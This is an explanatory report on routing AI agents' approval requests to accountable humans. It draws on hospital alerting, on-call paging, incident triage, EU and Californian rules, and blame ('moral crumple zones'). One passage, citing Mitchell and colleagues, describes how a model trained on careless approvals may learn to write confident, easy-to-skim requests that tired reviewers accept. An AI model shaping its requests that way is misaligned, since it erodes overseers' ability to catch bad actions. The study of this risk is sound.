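Hospitals have stricter rules for results that could mean immediate danger, such as a potassium level high enough to stop the heart. In 2005, the Massachusetts Coalition for the Prevention of Medical Errors advised hospitals to specify who receives such a result, who receives it if that person is unavailable, how quickly it must arrive, and how the recipient acknowledges it. Under its guidance, the most urgent results must reach a clinician within an hour, the next most urgent by the end of the shift, and the rest within three days.

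Suppose a laboratory technician finds a dangerous potassium level at 14:00. The technician phones the doctor who ordered the test. If that doctor hasn't answered by 14:15, the technician phones the covering doctor. Whoever answers reads back the patient's name and the result, and the technician records who answered and when. Reading back catches misheard numbers and takes more attention than tapping a button.

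Accreditation rules require hospitals to check that this works. For example, the Joint Commission requires critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, to evaluate how promptly they report critical results. An equivalent check for the Friday order would measure the time between the agent sending each request and a manager with authority seeing it.

These rules get the result to a clinician, but ensuring treatment also requires someone to keep the case open until the patient has been seen. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (Reece, Neal and colleagues, 2021) describes a radiology department that did this for abnormal breast scans. The department wrote to the women, arranged their further tests and tracked each case. If it couldn't reach a woman, it asked for help from the clinician who had referred her.

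Only 1% of the women went without follow-up. In other studies in the review, between 7.2% and 33% had no follow-up within three months, although the studies used different definitions and groups of women. Three months after the scan, 7.7% of the primary care clinicians still didn't know about the abnormal result. Most of their patients still got follow-up, because the system didn't depend on the clinician reading a message.

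A randomised trial in the same review provides stronger evidence for giving someone the job of seeing a case through. Women in one group had a nurse who explained their results, reminded them about appointments and helped with practical obstacles. After 60 days, 23% of them had not completed their follow-up, compared with 43% of women who received ordinary care. At eight months, the figures were 10% and 34%. The nurses' explanations may have helped as much as their persistence, but the trial did not test the two separately.

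### An AI alert for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to look for signs of sepsis in patients' electronic records. When it flags a patient, a clinician opens the alert and either confirms that sepsis is likely or dismisses the alert.

In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study, Roy Adams and colleagues examined TREWS, a sepsis alert system, at five hospitals where it monitored 590,736 patients. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest of that group.

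After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with early confirmation. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%. A companion paper by Katharine Henry and colleagues found that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter with early confirmation, so it is plausible that faster treatment helped.

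But the researchers did not decide at random which alerts clinicians would confirm early. A patient with a high fever and an obvious infection is easy to recognise, and may also be easier to treat than one with vague symptoms. A clinician who answers alerts promptly may be more attentive in other ways, or may work on a ward with more staff. Statistical adjustment can't account for these differences if they aren't in the records.

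The comparison group also included alerts that clinicians dismissed or never opened, not just those they confirmed late, so part of the difference could come from failing to recognise sepsis at all. A company would make the same mistake if it compared orders approved within five minutes with all its other orders and credited any difference in quality to the quick reply, when managers probably approve the simplest orders first.

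Later studies of other sepsis alerts compared care with and without an alert, which avoids sorting patients by how their clinicians responded. In 2024, Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a system called COMPOSER. That was a before-and-after study, so other changes in care could have contributed.

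A trial by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, is stronger evidence. It covered about 60,000 patients on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia and randomised the order in which the wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple score instead of machine learning, and the trial compared having an alert with having none, so it doesn't show how much a faster reply helps. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise something that changes the speed of the reply, such as whether an unanswered alert goes to a second clinician after 15 minutes.

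Henry and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those. On the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, only 1% of alarms needed action. The two systems differ in many ways, but people have more reason to open a message when more than a third of such messages matter than when 1% do.

### What carries over to AI agents

A bedside alarm reports something that is already happening to a patient. If nobody comes, the patient may get worse, and the monitor can't prevent that. An agent asking for approval can often wait before acting, so if nobody answers its request to approve the Friday order, the order is late. The agent's designer can therefore give people longer to answer and contact them one at a time.

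Some messages from agents are more like alarms. Suppose the purchasing agent notices that a faulty program elsewhere in the company is paying the same invoice every minute. The agent can stop its own work, but the payments will continue. The agent's warning needs a short timeout and possibly two recipients at once, like the alarm for the patient whose heart has stopped. It should also look and sound different from an approval request.

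AAMI gives the example of delaying low-oxygen alarms by 30 seconds, since many of them clear up by themselves. A delay like this is useful for only some of an agent's problems. If a supplier's website is down, the agent can keep trying for a few minutes before it tells anyone. But an order above the approval limit will still be above it 30 seconds later, so a delay would only leave the manager less time to reply.

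Nurses can also check an alarm by looking at the patient. A manager often has only the agent's account of an order, and if the agent has misread the supplier's terms, the request will look normal. The finding that nurses answer important alarms within a minute may therefore not apply to managers unless they can see the original quote and contract as well as the agent's summary.

Most approval requests resemble abnormal test results more than alarms, because both need a decision from someone with authority and both can sit unread without making a sound. A company can easily copy the Houston investigation by grouping its agents' requests by the rule that chose the recipient, then counting how many in each group got no decision in time. If one group does far worse than the rest, as the laboratory's alerts did, somebody should phone the listed recipient and ask whether they knew the requests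 were theirs to answer.

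## What do on-call rotas teach?

Websites can fail at any hour, so many software companies keep an on-call rota, a schedule that puts one engineer on duty at a time, often with a second as backup. When monitoring software detects an urgent fault, it sends the engineer on duty an alert called a page.

### How a page reaches someone

In PagerDuty, a company links each of its services, such as a shop's payment system, to one escalation policy. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* describes how the page then moves:

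1. A fault triggers an incident, and the software looks up the policy for that service.
2. The software immediately notifies the person on duty at the policy's first level.
3. A timer starts. If the person acknowledges the incident before it runs out, the page goes no further.
4. If nobody acknowledges, the software notifies the next level, typically the backup, and starts another timer.
5. Later levels might include a manager. If nobody on the list responds, the software can repeat the whole sequence up to nine times.

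The timer defaults to 30 minutes, but the company can set it as low as one minute for a level with one person, or three minutes for a level with several. The software skips levels with nobody on duty. After the last repeat, it stops sending notifications and leaves the incident assigned to the last person it tried, even though that person may have missed every notification.

Companies wait different lengths of time before escalating. The software company GitLab publishes a policy for one support team that escalates from one named person to the next after ten minutes. *How do escalate to the next schedule?* (Butt, 2024) describes a policy that escalates to a manager after 15 minutes.

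A timer can also be too short. Xitoring's *What Are Escalation Policies?* gives the example of an engineer who needs four minutes to wake up, find a laptop and open the alert. With a three-minute timer, every page reaches the backup, who soon learns to ignore pages. This is vendor advice rather than a research finding, but a company can check it against its own records of how long people take to acknowledge an alert.

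### Google's limits on pages and shifts

Google has published the rules for its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. The figures below come from Google's *Being On-Call*.

| Rule | Google's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Typically 5 minutes for urgent services, 30 for others | How much downtime the service can afford |
| Incidents per 12-hour shift | At most 2 | Each takes 6 hours on average, including follow-up |
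| Share of an engineer's time on call | At most 25% | A choice, so that at least half their time goes to engineering projects |
| Engineers in the rota | At least 8 at one site, or 6 at each of two | The 25% limit, plus a judgement about team size |

A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so a 30-minute response would be too slow. The minimum of eight engineers is based on having two on duty each week, so each engineer is on duty one week in four.

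Only the six-hour average is a measurement, and Google doesn't publish the data behind it. The other figures are choices or follow from those choices. They come from long experience, but Google doesn't report any comparison of teams that follow these rules with teams that don't.

Google also requires every page to call for an immediate human action that the system can't take itself, according to its chapter *On-Call*. The same chapter describes a similar rule at the note-taking company Evernote, which pages someone only for problems that need immediate action. Problems that can wait until the next working day go to the team by email, and the rest appear only in reports.

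By this standard, the Friday order may not justify paging anyone. If waiting until Monday would cost 500 euros, the agent could put the request in Monday's queue, but if the delay would stop a production line, it should page someone.

Google tests new alerts before they can page anyone, for example by emailing the author each time the alert would have gone off. It suggests testing for about a week. A company could test a new approval rule the same way, counting the requests it would generate before any of them interrupts a manager.

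### Handover and incident command

At Google, an engineer finishing a shift emails a handover note to the next engineer, who reads it before starting. New teams get a longer handover. When a team in California took over three services from colleagues near Seattle, its experienced members first shadowed the old team's shifts. They then went on duty themselves, with the old team as backup.

Approval requests need a handover too. Suppose Ana, a procurement manager, has asked a supplier to explain a price, and her shift ends before the answer arrives. Ben, who takes over, needs to know what she asked and when the approval request expires, and the software should show the request as his. In PagerDuty, an open incident keeps the escalation policy it started with, so correcting the list of recipients at 19:35 won't affect a request sent at 19:30 unless someone also reassigns that request.

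Many companies put one person, often called the incident commander, in charge of the whole response to a serious incident. At Evernote, the software pages an incident manager, and the team chooses one person to keep a record and another to handle communication. Google recommends a formal arrangement like this when several teams are involved or when nobody can yet say how long the problem will last.

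The same arrangement would suit a fault that affects many agents. Suppose a supplier's price list has a misplaced decimal point and 40 purchasing agents ask for approval at once. If five managers each handle eight requests, some may approve orders that others reject. One person in charge could hold all 40 orders while a colleague calls the supplier. The evidence for a single commander comes from practice, and neither company reports testing the arrangement.

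### How often incidents reach the wrong team

Researchers have better data on misrouting. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) examined 20 Microsoft services. The share of incidents that staff had to reassign to another team ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%. It was about 10% for a typical service but above 40% for five. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2019) found a range of 5.43% to 68.26% across eight services.

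The 2019 study of 20 services also reports that reassignment multiplied the time needed to find the right team by ten, on average. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figure but applies it to a different measure, the time needed to bring an incident under control.

The original figure also adds nothing to the reassignment rate and doesn't show how long the delays were. For all 20 services, the reported multiple is 1 divided by the share of incidents reassigned. The service with 4.11% reassigned has a multiple of 24.32, and the one with 91.58% has a multiple of 1.09. This would happen if the researchers compared the time taken by reassigned incidents with the average for all incidents, and counted those that went straight to the right team as taking no time.

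*Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence from nine months of records involving Microsoft's physical networking team. Misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve as those sent directly to the responsible team. The researchers warn that these incidents may also have been harder to solve, so misrouting probably didn't cause the whole difference. But of 200 rerouted incidents they examined closely, 122 had involved at least one team unnecessarily.

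They also estimated that perfect routing would cut the time to bring incidents under control by 32% at low severity and 47.4% at medium severity, but by only 0.15% at high severity, because every team joins those incidents from the start. These estimates are a better guide to the value of good routing than the tenfold figure.

Alerts are easier to route when they identify the affected system. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 90.7% of incidents detected by Microsoft's monitors reached the right team first time. Alerts from these monitors can include the failing service's name in the title. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, though this may be partly because people report more puzzling problems. An agent should likewise state in its request which rule stopped it and which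 budget or system the action would affect.

Microsoft now uses AI agents to route some incidents. *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which agents representing different teams negotiated over who should take an incident. They chose correctly up to 97% of the time and cut the time to involve the right team by up to 91%. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* reports that six teams were using a simpler version by January 2025, with 90% accuracy. If a team's agent rejects an incident, it sends the incident back, transfers it or leaves it in the queue for an engineer. An approval request left in a queue like that could expire before anyone saw it.

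### The Friday order on a rota

Suppose Ana is on duty on Friday evening with Ben as her backup, and both may approve 60,000 euros. The head of purchasing owns the request and is third in line. The request goes out at 19:30 and expires at 19:40.

A review takes six minutes on average in Besanson's sample settings, so somebody has to start by 19:34. That leaves four minutes to find a reviewer, or two minutes each for Ana and Ben to respond. The head of purchasing would hear about the order at 19:34 and have to start the review immediately. The table shows when Ben would hear about the order under different timers.

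| Timer | When the software contacts Ben | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 19:32 | 8 minutes, enough for a prompt reply and an average review |
| 5 minutes, Google's response time for urgent services | 19:35 | 5 minutes, less than an average review |
| 10 minutes, as at GitLab | 19:40 | None |
| 30 minutes, PagerDuty's default | 20:00 | None, because the request expired 20 minutes earlier |

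If a company connects its agents to a paging service and keeps the default settings, the backup would therefore never get a chance to answer.

Even the two-minute timer fails if the review takes longer than average. A 30-minute limit for the request would be better. The software could contact Ana at 19:30, Ben at 19:35 and the head of purchasing at 19:40. The head of purchasing would then have until 19:54 to start a review of average length. If the request expires anyway, the default action applies.

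Staffing the rota is harder. With only two managers, each is on duty every evening and weekend, either as the first contact or as the backup. Google's 25% limit would require eight people who can approve 60,000 euros, and few companies would want that many. A company could instead cover only the early evening and hold large orders that arrive later.

Google's limit of two incidents a shift doesn't transfer directly to agent escalations either. It allows for 12 hours of work, enough for 120 six-minute approvals. Nobody should be woken 120 times in a night, so a company needs a limit on interruptions as well as on working time.

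### The cost of night duty

A short response time restricts what people can do even when no page arrives. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) points out that an engineer with 30 minutes to respond can go to dinner or the cinema with a laptop. With five minutes, they can't go much further from home or the office than the laundry room. The two-minute timer would make the purchasing rota stricter than Google's rota for its most urgent services, although a manager may need only a phone to acknowledge a request.

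Google cites research showing that night shifts harm health, and prefers to divide a rota between distant sites so that each team works during its own daytime. It also compensates engineers for duty outside normal hours with money or time off, up to a cap that discourages anyone from taking too many shifts.

Tired or stressed people may also decide badly. Google warns that an engineer paged for the fourth time in a week may assume the cause is the same as the previous three times. A manager woken by a fourth order from the same supplier could likewise assume it is like the previous three and approve it without reading it. Google bases this warning on general research about stress and on experience, and doesn't report how often its engineers make such errors.

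The company should compare these costs with what out-of-hours cover would save. If one large order a month arrives outside office hours and each delay costs 500 euros, cover can save at most 500 euros a month. Paying two managers to stay near their phones every evening and weekend would probably cost more.

### How a page differs from an approval request

A page usually reports a fault that somebody has to repair, but an engineer on duty can often restore the service at night with a temporary fix and leave the permanent repair for the morning. In the 2025 study of Microsoft's AI services, engineers dealt with 15.2% of serious incidents by going back to an earlier version or setting. Only 7.6% needed a code change, and 19.7% cleared up without intervention. For an order above the approval limit, the closest thing to a temporary fix is to hold it or reserve the goods.

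A misrouted fault report is also easier to notice than a misrouted approval request. If a page about a broken database reaches the network team, its engineers find that the network is working and pass the page on. The database stays broken until the right team responds. But if an approval request wrongly reaches an IT engineer who presses "approve", the request looks settled. Microsoft's researchers could count reassignments because people had noticed the mistakes. A company that counts only returned approval requests will miss those the wrong person answered, so the software has to check the reviewer's authority before it accepts the answer.

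Acknowledging an alert causes a related problem because it stops the automatic steps. Butt asked how an engineer who had already acknowledged an alert could still bring in the manager. The engineer had to do it by hand from the open alert. On Friday, an IT engineer who can't approve the order could stop its timer by acknowledging the request. Only people who can decide the request should be able to stop the timer.

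An acknowledgement timeout can catch work that someone has accepted but not finished. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, from the paging company incident.io, describes a timeout that restarts the escalation if the alert is still active. Approval software could do the same while a request remains undecided. If Ana acknowledges the order at 19:32 and then forgets it, a second notification at 19:34 would still leave time for an average review. But no alarm will go off if she approves a bad order, so somebody has to check her decisions later to find the mistake.

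### AI agents that take the first page

Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents on call. PagerDuty began offering an agent for escalation policies on 31 July 2026 (*SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access*, 2026). According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, the agent starts investigating when the incident begins, while the software pages a human as usual. The agent does not replace a step in the policy or delay the page.

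Microsoft describes a different design, in which its agent acknowledges the alert and investigates while the engineer sleeps. Depending on its settings, the agent then fixes the fault or recommends a fix for the engineer to approve. In PagerDuty, the agent's acknowledgement would also stop the page from going to the backup. If the agent can't fix the fault and nothing else wakes the engineer, its recommendation could wait until morning while customers can't use the service.

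Microsoft's ready-made plan for handling PagerDuty incidents lists an autonomous response only for the highest priority. A company that adopts this plan should check whether a human still gets called about its most serious incidents. It would be safer to record the agent's acknowledgement separately and keep the timer for a human response running.

An agent can do useful work before a person decides. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 02:33 on a Sunday in the system that serves Amazon's Kiro coding tools. An agent with read-only access to the company's cloud accounts ruled out other explanations and posted a diagnosis after 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read it and chose what to do next. The team selected this one case, so it doesn't show how often the agent is right.

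Other agents try to repair the fault before they page anyone. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their agent is the first to respond to most engineering alerts at one customer, Reducto. It often fixes medium-severity problems, or writes and tests a code change before asking an engineer to review it. At another customer, it handled half of all incidents without help. The company that sells the agent supplied these figures, and it doesn't report how often the agent should have paged someone sooner.

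Engineers disagree about how far to trust AI agents to diagnose faults. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as excellent at searching system records but weaker at telling causes from coincidences. Rachleff and colleagues (October 2026) say that agents used to declare an answer too early but have improved a great deal over the past year. Their agent found and repaired every fault in SREGym, a test based on real incidents.

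In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the software founder Nawaz Dhandala says he would now let an agent take on-call shifts, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. His agent would prepare a repair and then wake an engineer to approve it. Darin Pope, also on the programme, doubts that he could do the same. According to the programme notes, Dhandala's team of 22 engineers produces half a million lines of code a week and reads almost none of it. The engineer who is woken may therefore have to approve a change to code that no human has read.

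An agent that decides when to wake people can mistake a serious fault for a minor one. A company can limit the damage by letting the agent delay a page for five minutes but not cancel it. The paging software would cancel the page only if the monitor showed that the service was working again.

An approval request has no monitor to provide that check, so an agent shouldn't be able to cancel the request to Ana. It could still gather the supplier's quote, the remaining budget and the prices of earlier orders for her. It should do this while the software contacts her, because an investigation as long as the one at Amazon would finish after the Friday order expired.

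## Who answers for an escalation that went wrong?

If the Friday order goes wrong, the supplier will complain to the company, and the company will look for the person who should have handled the request. That person is easy to find if the settings file lists a name, but the name doesn't show whether they could have done anything. AI laws mostly put duties on companies, but the EU's law also describes the people a company must appoint.

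### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the Act's rule on human oversight, mainly covers design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

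For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control. If one person leaves a match to the other, the deployer may not act on it, so this rule is safer than letting either of two people answer an alert.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't mention time or the number of requests each person handles. A regulator might read "support" to include enough colleagues to share the work, but the Act doesn't specify this.

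Neither article sets a general time limit for answering an AI system, so the ten-minute limit on the Friday order is the company's own choice. The time limits in Article 26 apply to other duties. A deployer that thinks its system poses a risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". Deployers must also keep their systems' logs for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, without changing the wording of either article.

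| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, education, credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. It was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared by then.

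If a company starts using a hiring agent before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, since buying office paper is unlike any of the listed uses, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be covered. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or isn't high-risk. It also warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume this satisfies Article 26. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who is trained to judge an agent's request or available to receive it.

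The amended Act requires every company that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### California's 30-second rule

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code sets a response time for one kind of escalation involving cars with no human operator inside. Legislators passed it in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026.

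According to FindLaw's copy of the law, a driverless-car company must run a free telephone line for dispatchers, police and other emergency staff whenever its cars are on public roads. A human must answer within 30 seconds, both on that line and on a voice link inside each car. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If officials tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, it must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

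The law puts this duty on the company, so if a single operator has 20 callers waiting, the company rather than the operator has broken it, by not providing enough operators. Legislators would understandably want a limit on waiting after the 53-minute call to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

The state enforces the rule mainly through permits. The motor vehicle department may not renew, reinstate or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies fully. Enforcement therefore relies on the company's word, at least at first.

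The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that, since April 2026, the department can restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather its cars may drive. Before that, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty.

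A robotaxi company could answer every call within ten seconds and still leave a car in front of a fire station for an hour. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a newer rule under which the state will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A company with AI agents likewise needs to measure both the time until somebody takes on a request and the time until somebody decides it.

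### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can do, deciding when a human must approve an action, and dividing responsibilities clearly among the people and companies involved. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain answerable under existing law for what their agents do.

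In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 framework for managing AI risks recommends documenting who does what and making executives responsible for decisions about risk. The framework is voluntary for companies, but in April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to ensure human oversight and accountability for high-impact uses of AI.

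| Rule or guidance | Who is bound | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No general limit |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38751 | Driverless-car companies, since July 2026 | 30 seconds to answer a call |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Nobody | No general limit |
| US risk management framework | Nobody | No general limit |
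| White House memorandum of April 2025 | Federal agencies | No general limit |

Ordinary law also applies to AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for them.

When several companies are involved, deciding which one answers for the failure can be harder. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's sign-in systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or organisation. This would help an outsider find the right company, but the company would still have to work out what went wrong internally.

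### Blame for the nearest person

Naming one owner helps get requests answered, but it also gives the company somebody to blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

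In October 2017, Equifax dismissed a senior executive for not forwarding a warning about Apache Struts. The next day, its former chief executive told Congress that an individual's mistake had prevented the repair. The dismissal did not fix the unclear lines of authority in Equifax's IT management.

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked an expert panel whether it agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts agreed. The organisers recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that uses it.

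A company can both put a name on a form and record what everyone else is responsible for, but the first is much easier. The panel's answers are also opinions, and the experts had no results comparing companies that followed the advice with those that didn't.

### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. SmarterArticles describes the three arrangements they found.

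| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Decide, and answer for the decision |
| Arbiter | The AI | Explain the AI's decision to the customer |
| Manager | The AI, by default | Follow its plan or justify departing from it |

The gap between responsibility and power is widest in the arbiter role. A bank employee might have to tell a customer that the system has refused a loan, without knowing why or being able to change the result. Workers wanted explanations they could pass on and a way to report facts missing from the system's data, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

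The study shows that this problem exists, but 16 interviews, chosen for contrast, can't show how common it is. The researchers also didn't interview the managers who bought the systems or the engineers who built them.

An owner of escalations should be in a better position, because the agent is supposed to wait for their decision. But they can end up in the arbiter arrangement without anyone planning it. If the purchasing manager can approve with one tap but has to explain every refusal in writing, approving the agent's proposal becomes the default. Requiring a short reason for both answers would remove that imbalance.

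Responsibility can also become diluted when many agents or people handle a task, which a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls a "responsibility cascade". In the purchasing case, one agent might choose the supplier, a second draft the order and a third check it before the manager approves it. Each step looks reasonable because another agent has handled the one before, and the manager is the only person named in the record. The paper describes the problem conceptually and doesn't measure how often it happens.

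Another 2026 proposal, from a group at Harvard, borrows from the rules of medieval England, which put dogs, foxes and wolves in different legal classes. The group would classify AI agents in a similar way and hold whoever controls an agent liable for it. In many companies, that would be whoever can switch off the agent or change its limits. The manager who receives its requests often can't do either.

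### Oversight that weakens the overseer

The way a company organises the owner's job may also make the owner worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

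Suppose a procurement manager used to negotiate with suppliers every week. After two years of approving an agent's orders, she may no longer know what a fair price is or notice an unusual contract term. She still has the authority to refuse an order, but less of the knowledge she needs to use it well. Unlike approval fatigue, this problem can't be fixed with rest.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approvals could make the agent worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the model on them, the model may learn to write confident, easy-to-skim requests that tired people accept. Reviewers would then find it harder to spot a bad order, and their approvals would be even less reliable for training.

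Most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from developers describing their own experience. It supports the concern that managers will lose their skills but doesn't show how quickly this will happen. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it works through a plan. That makes the job harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

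Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and removing targets that reward quick approval. The purchasing manager, for example, could negotiate one contract a month herself. She could also write down the price she expects before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the agent's figure doesn't influence hers.

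Some remedies can create new grounds for blame. A company might record how long each manager spends on a request to notice when someone needs a break. If it then uses the same figures in pay reviews, managers may leave requests open to look careful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. It is better to respond to a missed test request by reducing the manager's workload or retraining them than by punishing them.

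### When it is fair to hold the owner responsible

The moral crumple zone is an objection to giving someone responsibility without control. A company can address much of this objection by giving the person who owns escalations what the job requires. The EU AI Act covers some of these requirements, but not the two that depend most on staffing.

| What the owner needs | In the purchasing case | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
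|---|---|---|
| Time | A review can finish before the request expires | Not mentioned |
| Information | The original quote and the budget, as well as the agent's summary | Article 14, in general terms |
| Authority | The power to refuse the order and stop the agent | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Competence | Training, and enough practice to judge a price | Article 26 |
| A manageable load | Few enough requests to read each one | At most implied by "support" |

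The owner also has to know about the role and accept it, and a register of owners can record both. If any of these conditions is missing, the owner should be able to report it and get it fixed. A manager who reports that she receives 22 requests an hour and can properly review only ten has done her part. If her director changes nothing, the director answers for the orders she misses.

The company still answers for the number of reviewers, the time limits, the default action and the choice of agent. In the Knight Capital case, for example, a technician made the installation mistake, but the SEC charged the company, which paid a $12 million penalty.

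If the company takes all the blame, the owner has less reason to answer, and the request may again belong to nobody. As Barron pointed out, a named person should have something to lose by ignoring a request, but they don't have to risk being fired. Meta made reviews faster by naming reviewers, without adding any penalty. A company can require an owner to explain a missed request and help prevent the next one, and discipline only people who could have acted and chose not to.

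### The manager who never saw the request

Suppose the Friday order expires at 19:40 and the company loses 500 euros because the goods arrive late. On Monday, a director sees that the request went to a procurement manager and asks her why she didn't answer. She had finished work at 18:00 and never saw it.

She had no time to review the order, no information about it and no duty to be available, so it would be unfair to blame her just because her name was in the settings file. The director should ask who allowed the agent to place large orders in the evening, and who set a ten-minute limit without checking that anyone would be on duty. If the head of purchasing had agreed to be the owner, he or she should explain why there was no cover. If nobody had agreed, whoever put the agent into service without an owner has to answer for that.

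Small changes to the facts would change who answers for what.

| What happened | What the manager answers for | What the company answers for |
|---|---|---|
| She was off duty and never saw the request | Nothing | The missing cover and the short time limit |
| She was on duty, with too many requests ahead of it | Reporting the overload, if she had the chance | Too few reviewers or too many requests |
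| She acknowledged it at 19:32 and forgot | Forgetting a request she had taken on | Software that stopped contacting anyone else |
| She approved a bad order because the agent had misstated the price | Little, if she couldn't see the original quote | A request that left out the evidence |
| She had time and accurate information, and knowingly approved an order that broke the rules | Her decision | The order itself, in dealings with the supplier |

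If the order had gone through by default because nobody replied, she would be no more to blame for it. The company would have to deal with the supplier, and whoever chose that default would have to justify it.

She could share some responsibility if she had known for months that evening requests came to her phone and had told nobody. Once she reports the gap, fixing it becomes the job of someone who can change the rota or the agent's hours.

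To decide who was responsible in these cases, the company needs a record of where the agent sent each request, when it arrived, whether anyone opened it and who was on duty. It also needs earlier versions of the settings file and the name of whoever approved each change. Otherwise investigators may find only the manager's name, because the software saved no one else's.
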